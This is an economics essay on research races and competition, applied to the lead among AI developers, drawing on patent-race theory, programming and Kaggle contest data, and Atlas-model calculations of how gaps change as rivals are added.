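Cabral and Polak (2012) studied a market with a dominant firm and a small rival. When customers prefer the dominant firm's product more strongly, that firm has more reason to do research and its rival has less. Under the conditions they set out, the rival loses more incentive than the dominant firm gains, because the dominant firm would earn much of its extra profit even without doing more research.

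Underdogs sometimes win. Doraszelski (2003) gives the example of Celera Genomics, which started behind the Human Genome Project but beat it by completing a draft of the human genome in 2000. Doraszelski argues that earlier models could not explain such a race. In some, a firm's accumulated knowledge had no effect on its strategy, and in others the follower gave way to the leader.

AI developers that are behind have more reason to keep going than the followers in these models, since second place can still bring in customers. Developers also do not publish everything they are working on, and a training run may turn out better or worse than expected, so a follower can hope to jump ahead. A developer that pauses its spending may not have given up. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) found that when results arrive long after the investment, firms in a race spend less and take breaks from spending.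 With no delay, they would invest steadily until they became too pessimistic to continue. Discouragement probably matters most for developers that cannot afford another attempt.

### Races that never end

In a race with no finish line, firms don't always try hardest when they are level. In the perpetual race Hörner studied, a firm that is far enough ahead invests to put its rival out of reach and secure a lasting lead. A firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting that far ahead. This result depends on the race having no final prize. A long period in the lead is therefore valuable in itself, and overtaking a rival once doesn't decide the outcome.

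Whether the gap tends to grow depends on which firm works harder. According to *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly* (Budd, Harris and Vickers, 1993), the race tends to move toward positions where the two firms' combined payoff is higher. Profits push the race this way because the firm that prefers the outcome with the higher combined profit has more at stake. In the pre-emption example, one monopolist earns more than two competitors together ($36 million against $32 million), so the monopolist had $20 million at stake and the challenger $16 million.

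Research costs also matter, so the race can move toward positions where both firms can put in less effort. In simulations, Budd and colleagues found cases in which the laggard works harder even though every other influence favors the leader. The firms' pattern of effort moves them toward certain positions, which in turn sustain that pattern.

How firms compete for customers affects the combined payoff. Suppose the leader can make each unit for $4 and the laggard for $5, and the next invention would cut the winner's cost to $3. Customers buy 20 units minus one for every dollar of the price. If the firms undercut each other's prices, the one with the higher cost sells nothing, and winning the invention is worth $30 to the leader and $16 to the laggard. The leader therefore has more reason to pursue it. In the milder Cournot model, where firms choose how much to produce and both keep selling,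 winning is worth about $15 to the leader and $17 to the laggard.

Vickers finds the same contrast over a series of inventions. When price competition is fierce, the low-cost firm wins every time and becomes increasingly dominant. When competition is milder, the laggard wins each new invention, provided the inventions are not too large, so the lead keeps changing hands. Competition between AI developers falls somewhere in between. Customers can switch models fairly easily, which favors the leader, but not all of them choose the most capable model.

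A leader may also slack off because it has already done well. *Leadership Cycles* (Denicolò and Zanchettin, 2010) models an industry in which one leader and many outsiders compete to make the next improvement. The leader can do research more cheaply because it knows things that outsiders do not. A new leader earns modest profits because the product it has just overtaken is still good enough to keep prices down. Another success would let it charge more, so it does much of the industry's research.

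Each success also increases the profits that the next one would replace. Eventually this replacement effect outweighs the advantage of cheaper research, and the leader stops doing research and waits to be overtaken. Suppose each innovation improves the product by 20 percent, research costs outsiders five times as much as the leader, the interest rate is 5 percent, a 1 percent price rise cuts sales by 2 percent, and somebody innovates every five years on average. The leader's chances are then as follows.

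| Successes in a row | Leader's chance of making the next innovation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 14 percent |
| 3 | less than 1 percent |
| 4 | zero |

In this model, one-step leads are the most common, and longer leads are progressively rarer. The cycle occurs only if the leader's cost advantage is neither too small nor too large. In the example, if research cost outsiders more than six times what it costs the leader, outsiders would do no research and the same firm would lead forever. The cycle also disappears if a single innovation gives the leader full monopoly profits, because another success would then add too little to those profits.

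The leading AI developer could realistically have lower research costs than its rivals, since it can use its own unpublished results. It is less clear that developers' profits will stop growing after a few successes. As long as each new model opens up new uses and brings in customers, the leader has a reason to keep working.

### The inverted U

Competition can spur firms that are level and discourage firms that are behind. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined the two effects in a model of many industries, each with two firms that are either level or one step apart. When one firm leads, it earns a profit π and the follower earns nothing. Level firms split π if they cooperate fully on prices, and earn nothing if they compete fully.

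More competition gives level firms a stronger reason to get ahead, since they earn less by staying where they are. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. It also gives a follower less reason to catch up, because being level is no longer worth much. They name this the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. If h is the rate at which a follower catches up simply by copying, and Δ is the share of a leader's profit that a level firm does not get, the best rates of work are

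level firm: n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ) − h

follower: √(h² + n₀² + 2π) − h − n₀

The table uses π = 0.5 and h = 0.3.

| Level firm's profit, as a share of the leader's | Level firm's rate | Follower's rate | Rate of innovation in the industry | Share of time with one firm ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.785 | 58 percent |
| 27.5 percent | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.804 | 67 percent |
| Nothing | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.790 | 73 percent |

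Innovation first rises with competition and then falls, so its graph is an upside-down U. Firms are level more often when competition is weak, so the escape-competition effect dominates. When competition is strong, one firm is usually behind and discouraged. In this example the rise and fall are slight, but the average gap between the firms keeps growing as competition increases.

Aghion and colleagues found the same inverted U in data on 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that other patents cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked near the level of competition in the median industry. To check that competition was the cause, they used changes in competition that followed privatizations, European trade reforms and decisions by the competition authorities, and again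 found an inverted U.

Firms' productivity was also further apart in more competitive industries. However, that measure is the average gap between each firm and the best one, so it does not show how far the leader was ahead of its closest rival. The model cannot show how large a lead might become either, because it assumes that the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology whenever the leader advances. The leader can therefore never be more than one step ahead, and it does no research while it leads. That assumption fits AI only if followers can match the leader's last AI model as soon as the next one comes out.

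### What more rivals add

The inverted U concerns how fiercely two firms compete, not how many firms there are. Another rival lowers each developer's chance of winning, which reduces the return on its effort. It also raises the chance that someone else will win while a slow developer is still working. Which effect matters more depends partly on when developers pay for their research.

The table again covers the final step of the $1 billion race, with all developers level. In the first row, they pay x²/2 billion dollars a year until somebody wins. In the second, as in the race Loury studied, they choose a rate at the start and pay once, in this case x²/2 billion dollars.

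| | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer's rate, paying until somebody wins | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Each developer's rate, paying once at the start | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

If developers pay for their work as they go, extra rivals make everyone speed up. With more rivals the race will end sooner, so a fast pace is expensive only for a short time, and a developer that holds back will probably lose. If developers pay in advance, they save nothing when the race ends early. Their smaller chance of winning then matters more, so each one slacks off.

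The effect of adding rivals also depends on how similar their products are. Gilbert, Riis and Riis (2017) extended the model of Aghion and colleagues to more than two firms in *Stepwise Innovation by an Oligopoly*. In the model, when firms sold different but related products, the industry's rate of innovation peaked at three firms if the products were moderately similar and at five if they were close substitutes. Going from three firms to two reduced innovation by 16 percent in the first case and 20 percent in the second. With five or more firms, losing one made little difference.

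When products were identical and only firms with the best technology earned a profit, more firms generally meant more innovation. But in the same kind of market with only two firms, where the leader's discoveries did not help the laggard, fiercer competition reduced innovation by about 10 percent. Results about how hard two firms compete therefore cannot show how adding a third or fourth firm would affect innovation. Marshall and Parra (2019), in *Innovation and Competition*, likewise conclude that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how firms' profits vary with their positions in the market.

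Several established firms may also be worse at keeping newcomers out than a single one. Each would benefit if another paid to pre-empt a newcomer, so each has a reason to leave that to the others. Vickers shows that this can overturn Gilbert and Newbery's result, although the established firms can sometimes solve the problem with a joint venture. In *Innovation and Industry Evolution*, Reinganum studies one leader facing many challengers over a series of inventions and finds that a more inventive challenger soon replaces the leader.

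AI developers commit money to data centers years ahead, but they pay for salaries and electricity as they go and can cut back on these if a rival wins the customers they were hoping for. More rivals could therefore make each developer more cautious about ordering new data centers while giving it a reason to use its existing ones more heavily.

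## What happens to effort when rivals are added in contests and experiments?

In theory, an extra rival can make a developer speed up or slow down, depending on how the developer pays for research and how far behind it is. Researchers can't rerun AI development with a different number of companies to test this, but they can study programming contests, sports tournaments and laboratory games, where the number or strength of rivals often varies for reasons unrelated to how hard anyone is trying.

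### Software contests with 15 to 20 rivals

The best evidence on the effect of adding rivals comes from TopCoder, a company that runs online programming contests. In its regular contests, several hundred programmers had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems. TopCoder split them into "rooms" of at most 20, and each programmer competed mainly against the others in the same room. Correct solutions earned more points the sooner they were submitted. Room sizes varied slightly, partly because entrants rarely divided evenly and some people who signed up never appeared.

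*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses these accidental differences to compare rooms working on the same problem. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one room working on one problem. Almost all the rooms had 15 to 20 competitors.

Each extra competitor lowered a room's average score by 4.6 points, after allowing for differences in skill. Going from 15 competitors to 20 would lower the average by about 23 points, or 8 percent. The drop was similar in contests without cash prizes, so money cannot be the only reason. Everyone had the same 75 minutes, so "effort" here means concentration, which the researchers inferred from the scores.

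In the TopCoder rooms, the winning score fell by only 0.9 points per extra competitor, which is too little to distinguish from zero. As in the model of pure luck, each extra competitor is another chance at an exceptional score. For the winning score, this benefit roughly cancelled the loss of effort.

The balance depended on the type of problem. About half the problems belonged to a single domain, such as geometry or sorting, and had a standard solution method. The others combined several domains and needed a more original approach, so it was harder to predict how well anyone would do.

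| Change in points per extra competitor | All problems | One domain | Several domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | −4.6 | −8.1 | −2.3 |
| Winning score | −0.9 | −5.5 | +2.2 |

The standard errors are large enough that the gain of 2.2 points could easily be zero. The difference between the two kinds of problem is clearer. AI development includes both kinds. Training a larger model by a known recipe resembles a single-domain problem, while looking for a new method resembles the other kind, where an extra rival discourages effort less and raises the best result more.

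### Did the winner's margin change?

Boudreau and colleagues did not report the winner's lead over second place, but their other results allow a rough guess. In a room of 18 or 19 competitors, the runner-up's score is on average at about the 90th percentile of the distribution. Scores at that percentile fell by 9.4 points per extra competitor, while the winning score fell by 0.9. At first sight, each extra competitor widened the lead by more than 8 points.

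However, the runner-up in a larger room is also at a higher percentile, on average the 87.5th with 15 competitors and about the 90.5th with 20. This raises the second-best score and could cancel much or all of the fall. If scores were normally distributed and effort stayed the same, going from 15 competitors to 20 would shrink the lead by only 0.03 standard deviations. The TopCoder results therefore do not show whether extra rivals make the lead larger or smaller.

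### The strongest competitors may speed up

Adding rivals can make some contestants work harder and others work less, which an average can hide. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015), in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, tested a model by Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela in which contestants differ in skill. In the model, another rival changes little for weak contestants, because they already have almost no chance of winning. Contestants of middling skill lose much of an already modest chance, so they make less effort. The most skilled could beat most opponents easily, but they work harder in a larger field because they are more likely to meet someone nearly as good.

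Suppose the winner gets $100 and luck plays no part. Contestants know their own skill but only the general distribution of everyone else's. A contestant who is more skilled than a share s of the population pays 1/(1 + 4s) dollars for each point of score, so the cost ranges from $1 for the least skilled to 20 cents for the most skilled. With n contestants, each does best to aim for

score = 100 × [s^(n−1) + 4 × ((n − 1)/n) × s^n]

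| Score | 5 contestants | 10 contestants |
|---|---|---|
| More skilled than 50 percent | 16 | 0.5 |
| More skilled than 90 percent | 255 | 164 |
| More skilled than 99 percent | 400 | 417 |
| Most skilled possible | 420 | 460 |
| Average of all contestants | 73 | 43 |
| Average winner | 216 | 233 |
| Average runner-up | 99 | 112 |

When the field doubles from five contestants to ten, nearly all of them reduce their effort, and only about the top 2 percent work harder. The winner's average score still rises, because a field of ten is more likely to include somebody very skilled. The runner-up's average score also rises, so the average lead hardly changes, going from 117 points to 121.

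The TopCoder data fit this pattern. The 2015 study covered 2,775 programmers in 755 contests with cash prizes. When the number of competitors rose from 17 to 19, the least skilled hardly reacted and those in the middle did worse. Only the most skilled did better, and they accounted for about 5 percent of the observations, or about one person in a room of 18. If only one competitor speeds up, the lead should grow, but if two equally strong competitors speed up, it may not. Several AI developers have the money and staff to compete for first place, so they might all speed up.

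Boudreau and colleagues then fitted the model to the data and simulated rooms of 14 to 25 competitors. From the smallest room to the largest, the average score fell by 41 points and the maximum rose by 386. In the earlier study, by contrast, the winning score hardly changed. The simulated maximum seems to be the score of the most skilled programmer the model allows, and most real rooms have nobody that good. The simulation also extends beyond the room sizes in the data, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

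Who the rivals are matters as well as how many there are. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) examined 16,846 programmers in software contests who were randomly assigned to their opponents. On average, programmers did better against opponents they had a history of rivalry with. More skilled programmers benefited more, while less skilled ones did worse.

### Facing a superstar

If weak competitors try less hard when they have little chance of winning, one outstanding rival might discourage everyone else. *Quitters Never Win* (Brown, 2011) compared professional golfers' scores in tournaments that Tiger Woods entered with their scores in tournaments he missed. When Woods played, the other golfers took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. An earlier version of the study, quoted in The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect*, found this effect among the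 better golfers but not the weaker ones, and it disappeared when Woods was playing badly.

A good professional takes about 280 strokes over a four-round tournament, so 0.8 strokes is a small change, though it could matter in a close finish. If the runner-up was among those affected, Woods's lead would have grown without any improvement in his own play.

Other economists have disputed the finding. Connolly and Rendleman (2014), in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, argued that Brown's method was flawed and that the effect vanished once they corrected it. Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, repeated the analysis with their own data. They got estimates close to Brown's but could not rule out an effect of zero. They also studied women's golf and men's and women's alpine skiing, each with its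 own dominant athlete. They found little robust evidence that highly ranked competitors did worse, and weak signs that lower-ranked competitors in women's skiing did better.

One reason a superstar may not discourage others is that second place has a reward too, as it does for AI developers. Babington and colleagues describe a model by Stefan Szymanski and Tommaso Valletti with one strong contestant and two weak ones. As the strong contestant becomes unbeatable, the weak ones behave as if competing only for the second prize. The larger the winner's share of the prize money, the less effort the weak contestants make.

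### Watching the leaderboard

The TopCoder contests lasted little more than an hour, so competitors had hardly any time to fall behind and give up. Competitions on Kaggle, a website for prediction contests, typically last about three months. Teams can submit up to several hundred entries, and a public leaderboard shows scores as they come in. AI developers also compete on public leaderboards, where each can see how a rival's new model compares with its own.

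Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied 57 Kaggle contests with an average of 894 teams and a prize of about $30,000. Teams that were further behind the top score were more likely to quit. For each standard deviation further behind, the chance that an entry was the team's last rose by 2.8 percentage points, a large increase given that only about 6 percent of all entries were a team's last. Among teams that scored in the top quarter, however, being further behind made almost no difference to whether they quit.

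Lemus and Marshall also found that the number of entries fell by 2.2 percent overall just after somebody raised the top score by a clear margin. Teams that eventually finished in the top ten submitted about 5 percent more, while the others submitted about 4 percent fewer. Part of this difference may be circular, because some teams may have reached the top ten because they kept working. But if the pattern is real, a new top score discourages distant followers and motivates close ones. That would widen the gap between the strongest and weakest teams without protecting the leader.

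The leader may also change how hard it works. In sales contests described by Boudreau and colleagues, Pablo Casas-Arce and Francisco de Asís Martínez-Jerez found that leaders made less effort as their lead grew. A leader that relaxes while its closest rivals speed up will not keep a large lead for long.

Lemus and Marshall modeled each Kaggle contest and simulated it with and without a leaderboard to see whether the leaderboard did more to encourage or discourage teams. On average, it raised the number of entries by 21 percent and the best score by 1.7 percent, mainly because strong teams submitted more. It helped most in contests where strong teams' scores varied widely and the lead therefore changed more often. In about a fifth of the contests, however, it lowered the best score.

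They also ran 44 contests for university students and randomly gave half of the contests a leaderboard, which again raised both the number of entries and the best score. In a 2018 draft of the study, Lemus and Marshall also simulated different prizes and limits on the number of participants, and concluded that results depended most on what competitors could see about one another. Ten AI developers that publish their scores may therefore behave quite differently from ten that keep them secret.

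### Races in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can set the prize and the cost of effort, so they can predict how much effort a rational player would make. In an early experiment from 1987, Clive Bull, Andrew Schotter and Keith Weigelt found that average effort was generally close to this prediction, but individuals varied a great deal. According to Boudreau and colleagues, later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. In 1992, Schotter and Weigelt also found that people tried harder when the experimenters made players' costs of effort more equal.

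The laboratory evidence on races with several steps is mixed. Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues (2018), in *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation*, tested the theory behind the inverted U. They made competition fiercer by cutting the profits of players who were level. Level players then invested more in research, while those behind invested less, especially when the game was short. Fiercer competition also left fewer pairs of players level. These results agree with the theory, but Zizzo's experiment, as noted earlier, found little sign of discouragement.

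People may also be harder to discourage than rational players. In an all-pay auction, everyone pays their own bid but only the highest bidder wins, just as AI developers pay for their research whether or not they come first. In most experiments with these auctions, players bid too much, and their combined bids far exceed the value of the prize. Lemus and Marshall estimated that competitors' total costs also exceeded the prize in most Kaggle contests, although many competitors may have had other reasons to take part, such as impressing employers. If the heads of AI companies behave the same way, followers will give up less readily than models of rational firms predict.

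### An experiment with 3,000 companies

Companies may react differently from individuals. *Competing in the Dark*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, summarizes an experiment that Cullen, Faia and colleagues ran with about 3,000 Italian firms. The researchers asked firms how many of their competitors used AI or robots, then told a random half the true figures for firms of similar size in the same industry. On average, firms had underestimated their competitors' use by about 25 percentage points.

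Firms that learned the truth about their competitors' use of these technologies planned to use more robots, but their plans for AI hardly changed. The researchers suggest that many firms were already planning to use AI, and that a competitor's use of it is weak evidence of its value while companies are still experimenting. Firms may have planned to use more robots because they feared falling behind, or because they took their competitors' choices as evidence that robots are worth buying.

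This experiment looked at companies adopting technology rather than developing it. An Italian manufacturer that buys robots can benefit from them without beating every other manufacturer. The study shows that companies can be badly wrong about their competitors, and that correcting the mistake sometimes changes their plans. AI developers probably know more about one another's released models than the Italian firms knew about their competitors, but much less about unreleased ones.

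### How much carries over to AI developers?

TopCoder fixed its prizes in advance, whereas the money to be made from AI can grow as developers enter and attract customers. This growth could reverse the effect of added rivals on average effort. When Boudreau and colleagues let the prize money grow in proportion to the number of competitors, going from 14 to 25 competitors raised the average score by 113 points instead of lowering it by 41. If new AI companies mostly took customers from existing ones, the fixed-prize result would be a better guide to AI.

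AI developers can also change far more than how hard they concentrate. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not show how people or firms would change their working hours or investment. An AI developer can double its spending on chips, and its reaction to a rival may last for years because it has signed contracts for data centers. Some developers are also less free than a Kaggle team to continue after falling behind. If investors lose faith in a start-up, it may have to stop even if its managers want to continue.

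The size of the effects in these contests is therefore a poor guide to AI. It seems more likely that strong competitors near the top will keep going or speed up while weaker ones reduce their effort, since the TopCoder and Kaggle data both suggest this. Neither dataset can show what happens when a third developer joins two others, because the TopCoder rooms had at least ten competitors and the smallest Kaggle contest had 79 teams. Yet in many models, the first few rivals have the largest effect.

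## What do these reactions do to the lead when there are many rivals?

Contests show who works harder when rivals appear, but not how the lead changes as a result. A leader that eases off will lose ground, and the lucky developer that overtakes it may then ease off too. One way to calculate the lead that eventually results is to treat these reactions as fixed rules, such as "whoever is in front slows down". The rules ignore why a developer would behave this way.

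### A leader that slacks off

Suppose a follower makes 12 months of progress a year on average, so a lead of six months of progress is also a lead of six months in time. Luck changes each year's progress by a random amount with a standard deviation σ of 3 months. Whoever is in front makes δ = 1.5 months less progress a year than the others. These numbers are only for illustration.

The two-developer case needs only a short calculation with the square of the gap, which is the same whichever developer is ahead. Both developers' luck varies, so luck alone adds 2σ² a year to the average squared gap. The slack-off shrinks a gap of G by δ a year, which takes 2δG a year off its square. The lead stops growing, on average, when the two effects cancel:

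2σ² = 2δ × average lead, so average lead = σ²/δ

Here that is 9 ÷ 1.5, or six months. The lead keeps varying around this average. According to *Long Time Behavior of Finite and Infinite Dimensional Reflected Brownian Motions* (Banerjee and Budhiraja, 2022), a gap of this kind settles into an exponential distribution, so about one lead in ten is longer than 14 months and about one in ten is shorter than three weeks.

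For larger fields the answer comes from the Atlas model, which mathematicians devised to describe stock markets. Its particles move at random, except that the last one gets an extra push forward, as if it were carrying the others on its shoulders like the Titan Atlas. Turned back to front, it describes a race in which the leader is held back. Pal and Pitman (2007), in *One-Dimensional Brownian Particle Systems with Rank Dependent Drifts*, proved that all the gaps between neighbors settle into independent exponential distributions. For n developers,

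average lead = σ² / (2δ(1 − 1/n))

| Developers | Average lead (months) | Second to third (months) | First to last (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | – | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 14 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 31 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 85 |
| Unlimited | 3.0 | 3.0 | no limit |

However many rivals join, the lead never falls below half of what it was with two developers. Chatterjee and Pal (2007), in *A phase transition behavior for Brownian motions interacting through their ranks*, express the average lead as σ² divided by twice the leader's shortfall, which is how much slower the leader is than the average of the whole field. With two developers, the leader is half the field, so its slowdown also lowers the average, and its shortfall is only 0.75 months a year. The shortfall rises to 1.35 months with ten developers and can never exceed 1.5, twice the two-developer figure. Doubling the slack-off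 from 1.5 to 3 months a year would halve the lead in a field of any size, a larger reduction than adding any number of rivals to a two-developer race.

Here the lead is smaller than the gap between second and third, or at most equal to it, whereas it was larger when developers ignored one another and their scores followed a bell curve. The spread of the field becomes very large, because nothing in this rule helps a developer that has fallen far behind.

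These are long-run averages, which can take a very long time to reach. If two developers start level, the leader's average lead is 2.7 months after one year, 4.3 after four and 5.1 after eight. With ten developers, luck alone would take about 85 years to open a gap of 85 months between first and last, so the last column of the table is of little use for describing any real industry. For large numbers of developers, Banerjee and Budhiraja report only an upper limit on how long all the gaps take to settle. This limit grows roughly as the sixth power of the number of developers, though the true time may be much shorter.

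The slack-off also limits how long one developer stays in front. With two random walkers and no reactions, the average wait for the follower to catch up was infinite. With the slack-off, the gap closes at an average of 1.5 months a year, so the runner-up takes four years on average to close a six-month lead. In a field of ten, a typical lead of 3.3 months lasts at most 2.2 years on average, since any of the nine followers could catch up first. Over a long enough time, every developer leads equally often.

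### Changing who reacts

The formula for the lead also works for other rules, as long as the gaps between developers don't keep growing. The next table compares three rules with the same amount of luck, each giving an average lead of six months when there are two developers.

| Rule | Lead, 2 developers | Lead, 10 developers | Second to third, 10 developers | First to last, 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
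| The leader slows down | 6 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 85 |
| Everyone speeds up for each rival ahead and slows down for each rival behind | 6 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 17 |
| Only the last developer speeds up | 6 | 30 | 15 | 85 |

The last row is the original Atlas model. As the field grows, a 1.5-month speed-up by the developer in last place raises the field's average speed by less, so the leader's shortfall shrinks toward zero. The average lead is then three months times the number of developers. Going from two developers to ten therefore makes the lead five times as large, whereas under the first rule it nearly halves the lead.

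Chatterjee and Pal call the rule in the middle row a gravity model, because every developer is in effect pulled toward every other. It seems the most realistic of the three, since developers throughout the field respond to their positions. It produces the same lead as the first rule but keeps the other developers much closer together, so the leader stands out more.

In that row, the reaction to each individual rival weakens as the field grows. Each rival ahead adds 0.15 months of progress a year when there are ten developers, compared with 0.75 months when there are two, and each rival behind subtracts the same amount. If the reaction to each rival stayed at 0.75 months, the average lead with n developers would be 6/(n − 1) months, or 20 days with ten. Predicting how a new rival affects the lead therefore requires knowing whether it strengthens the leader's total reaction or only divides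 the same reaction among more companies.

Developers may also react by taking bigger risks. Suppose there are two developers, and whichever is behind gambles on unusual methods that double the standard deviation of its yearly progress to 6 months without changing the average. The calculation with squares still works, with the average of the two variances in place of σ². The average lead rises from 6 months to 15. The lead grows because some gambles fail and leave the follower further behind, while others put it far ahead. With more than two developers, a similarly simple formula exists only in special cases, such as when the variance changes by equal steps from each rank to the next.

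Chatterjee and Pal were interested in how much of a market the largest company holds. Companies' values grow by percentages, so they measured each company's position by the logarithm of its value. On this scale, a lead of one unit makes the leader 2.7 times as large as the runner-up. In the gravity model, if the average lead is one unit or less, every company's share of the total shrinks toward zero as the field grows. If the average lead is larger, the biggest company keeps a substantial share no matter how many rivals it has. With an average lead of two units, an unlimited number of companies would produce a market about as concentrated as one split equally between two firms. (The measure here is the sum of the squared market shares.)

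Some evidence suggests that real companies follow rules like these. Chatterjee and Pal note that the few largest companies in the stock market tend to grow slowest. This supports the slack-off as a description of what happens to large companies, though they may grow slowly for reasons unrelated to effort.

### When the field comes apart

A stable lead is possible only if the developers behind are faster, on average, than those in front. *Long time behaviour and mean-field limit of Atlas models* (Reygner, 2017) explains that this must be true wherever the ranking is divided, whether between first and second place, second and third, or any later pair. If it fails at any division, the field splits into groups that drift apart and eventually stop meeting.

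The lead has no stable size if the leader speeds up instead of slacking off. If the developer in front makes 1.5 months more progress a year than the others, its lead grows by an average of 1.5 months a year in the long run. Luck decides which developer ends up with that growing lead. In a race of two, the chance that the follower ever catches up is e^(−δG/σ²), where G is the current gap. That chance is 37 percent when the gap is six months and 5 percent when it is 18. Extra rivals make it more likely that somebody catches the leader, but with any finite number of them, one developer eventually takes a permanent lead.

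The only exception requires an endless supply of rivals. In *Stationary Gap Distributions for Infinite Systems of Competing Brownian Particles*, Sarantsev and Tsai (2016) show that a leader that speeds up can have a stable lead if the field behind it is infinite and gets denser and denser toward the back. So many developers are trying that some lucky one is always bursting out of the pack. Tsai (2017), in *Stationary Distributions of the Atlas Model*, gives the size of the gaps when the leader speeds up or slows down in such a field. In the notation used here,

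average lead = σ² / (2(δ + c))

where c is how much faster the front of the field moves than an average developer, thanks to these lucky arrivals. Crowding therefore has the same effect as slacking off, and the two simply add. If the leader speeds up by 1.5 months a year, δ is −1.5 and c has to be larger than 1.5. With σ at 3 months, the number of rivals would have to double at least every two months further back. There would be about 50 developers within a year of the leader and about 3,000 within two years. No AI race has anything like that many serious entrants, so crowding cannot be relied on to hold back a leader that keeps accelerating.

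The field splits differently if only the runner-up speeds up. Suppose the developer in second place makes six months more progress a year than everyone else, perhaps because investors will pay for a serious attempt at first place but not for a move from seventh to sixth. The runner-up soon catches the leader, the two swap places, and the new runner-up speeds up in turn. Each spends about half its time at the higher speed, so both gain about three months a year on the rest. After ten years they are at least 30 months ahead of the pack's average, but the leader's average lead over the other is only σ²/δ, or a month and a half.

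Once this has happened, the number of rivals no longer affects the lead, because a race among ten developers and a race among 100 both become a race between two.

A weaker speed-up takes much longer to have this effect. If the runner-up gained only 1.5 months a year, the pair would pull away from the pack by nine months every 12 years, and for decades a lucky follower could still join them. If the leader and the runner-up speed up by the same amount, they again leave the pack behind, but nothing keeps them close to each other. The lead between them then changes as it would between two random walkers, and usually grows with time. The lead depends on which front-runner speeds up more, and the programming and prediction contests do not show which one does, although they suggest some kind of split between strong and weak competitors.

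### The rat race

In all of these rules a developer reacts to its rank, so a leader that is one day ahead slacks off as much as a leader that is a year ahead. In *A Toy Model of the Rat Race* (2007), ben-Avraham, Majumdar and Redner made reactions depend on distance. Developers take turns in random order. On its turn, the leader advances by a random amount between zero and its current lead, while a follower advances by a random amount between zero and m times its distance from the leader. If m, called the catch-up factor, is less than 1, a follower can never overtake the leader.

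In a simplified version with two developers, each always advances by exactly half the maximum. The leader's turn multiplies the gap between them by 1.5. The follower's turn multiplies it by 1 − m/2, or by m/2 − 1 if the follower overtakes.

| Catch-up factor m | Leader's turn | Follower's turn | Gap after one turn each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | × 1.5 | × 0.8 | × 1.2 |
| 0.8 | × 1.5 | × 0.6 | × 0.9 |
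| 3 | × 1.5 | × 0.5, and the lead changes | × 0.75 |
| 4 | × 1.5 | × 1, and the lead changes | × 1.5 |

If followers are slow, the leader keeps pulling further ahead. Faster followers close the gap until it vanishes. Very fast ones overshoot by so much that the gap grows again, and the two developers keep overtaking each other by larger and larger margins. In the full model, where the advances are random, the typical gap grows when m is below about 0.60, shrinks to nothing when m is between 0.60 and 3.39, and grows when m is above 3.39.

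The average gap behaves differently from the typical gap. It grows whenever m is below 1 or above 2. If m = 0.8 in the simplified version, each turn is equally likely to multiply the gap by 1.5 or 0.6, so the average gap rises by 5 percent a turn. But one increase and one decrease together shrink the gap by 10 percent. After 20 turns, the typical gap is about a third of its original size, while the average over many races is 2.7 times the original. A few races in which the leader happened to get most of the turns account for the difference. AI development happens only once, so the typical gap is the better guide, but there is a small chance of a far larger lead.

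With more than two developers, ben-Avraham and colleagues relied mainly on simulations. Going from two developers to six lowered the lower threshold from 0.60 to about 0.4 and the upper one from 3.39 to about 1.6. As they added more developers, the thresholds seemed to approach 0 and 1. Extra rivals can therefore reverse the outcome even when everyone follows the same rule. At m = 0.5, the lead grows with two developers, but the gaps shrink with six. At m = 2, two developers converge, while six keep overtaking one another by growing distances.

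One reason for the lower threshold is that the leader takes half the turns in a race of two but only a sixth in a race of six, so it has fewer chances to extend its lead. The upper threshold probably falls because a developer at the back of a large field is far behind the leader and can land well beyond it when it jumps.

In the six-developer simulations with m just above 1.6, long quiet periods alternated with bursts of rapid progress. The developers were almost level during the quiet periods, but during the bursts the gap between first and last was nearly as large as all the progress anyone had made since the start. A single measurement of the lead could therefore have given almost any value, even though the rule never changed. When m was below 0.4, the original leader always stayed ahead, but the others remained fairly close.

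Oddly, everyone in the model stops when the gaps vanish, because developers advance only in response to one another. In the patent races, by contrast, firms worked hardest when they were level near the finish. The model also leaves out any progress developers would make without rivals. Its thresholds are therefore not estimates for AI, but one result does carry over. Catching up faster does not always make the lead smaller, because a follower that can close a large gap quickly may also be able to open one.

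### What fixed rules leave out

In these models, knowing the number of developers is of little use without knowing how they react. Going from two developers to ten cuts the lead by 44 percent if the leader slacks off, multiplies it by five if only the last developer speeds up, and doesn't change it once two front-runners have pulled ahead of the rest. In the rat race, it can turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. Changing how developers react while keeping their number fixed can also have all of these effects, and can let the lead grow without limit.

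But real developers can change how they react. The leader that slacks off loses a six-month lead in about four years, and a company that foresaw this might work harder. As in Hörner's perpetual race, foresight can lead a developer to speed up instead of slacking off when its lead is large, which would make large leads last longer than the exponential distribution implies.

In these models, a developer can also speed up for free and indefinitely. The runner-up that gains six months a year is working 50 percent faster than the rest. If spending rises with the square of the rate of work, as in Vickers's race, it would have to spend 2.25 times as much as the others every year. A developer that cannot afford this will fall back among the others, and the leading pair may become a single leader.

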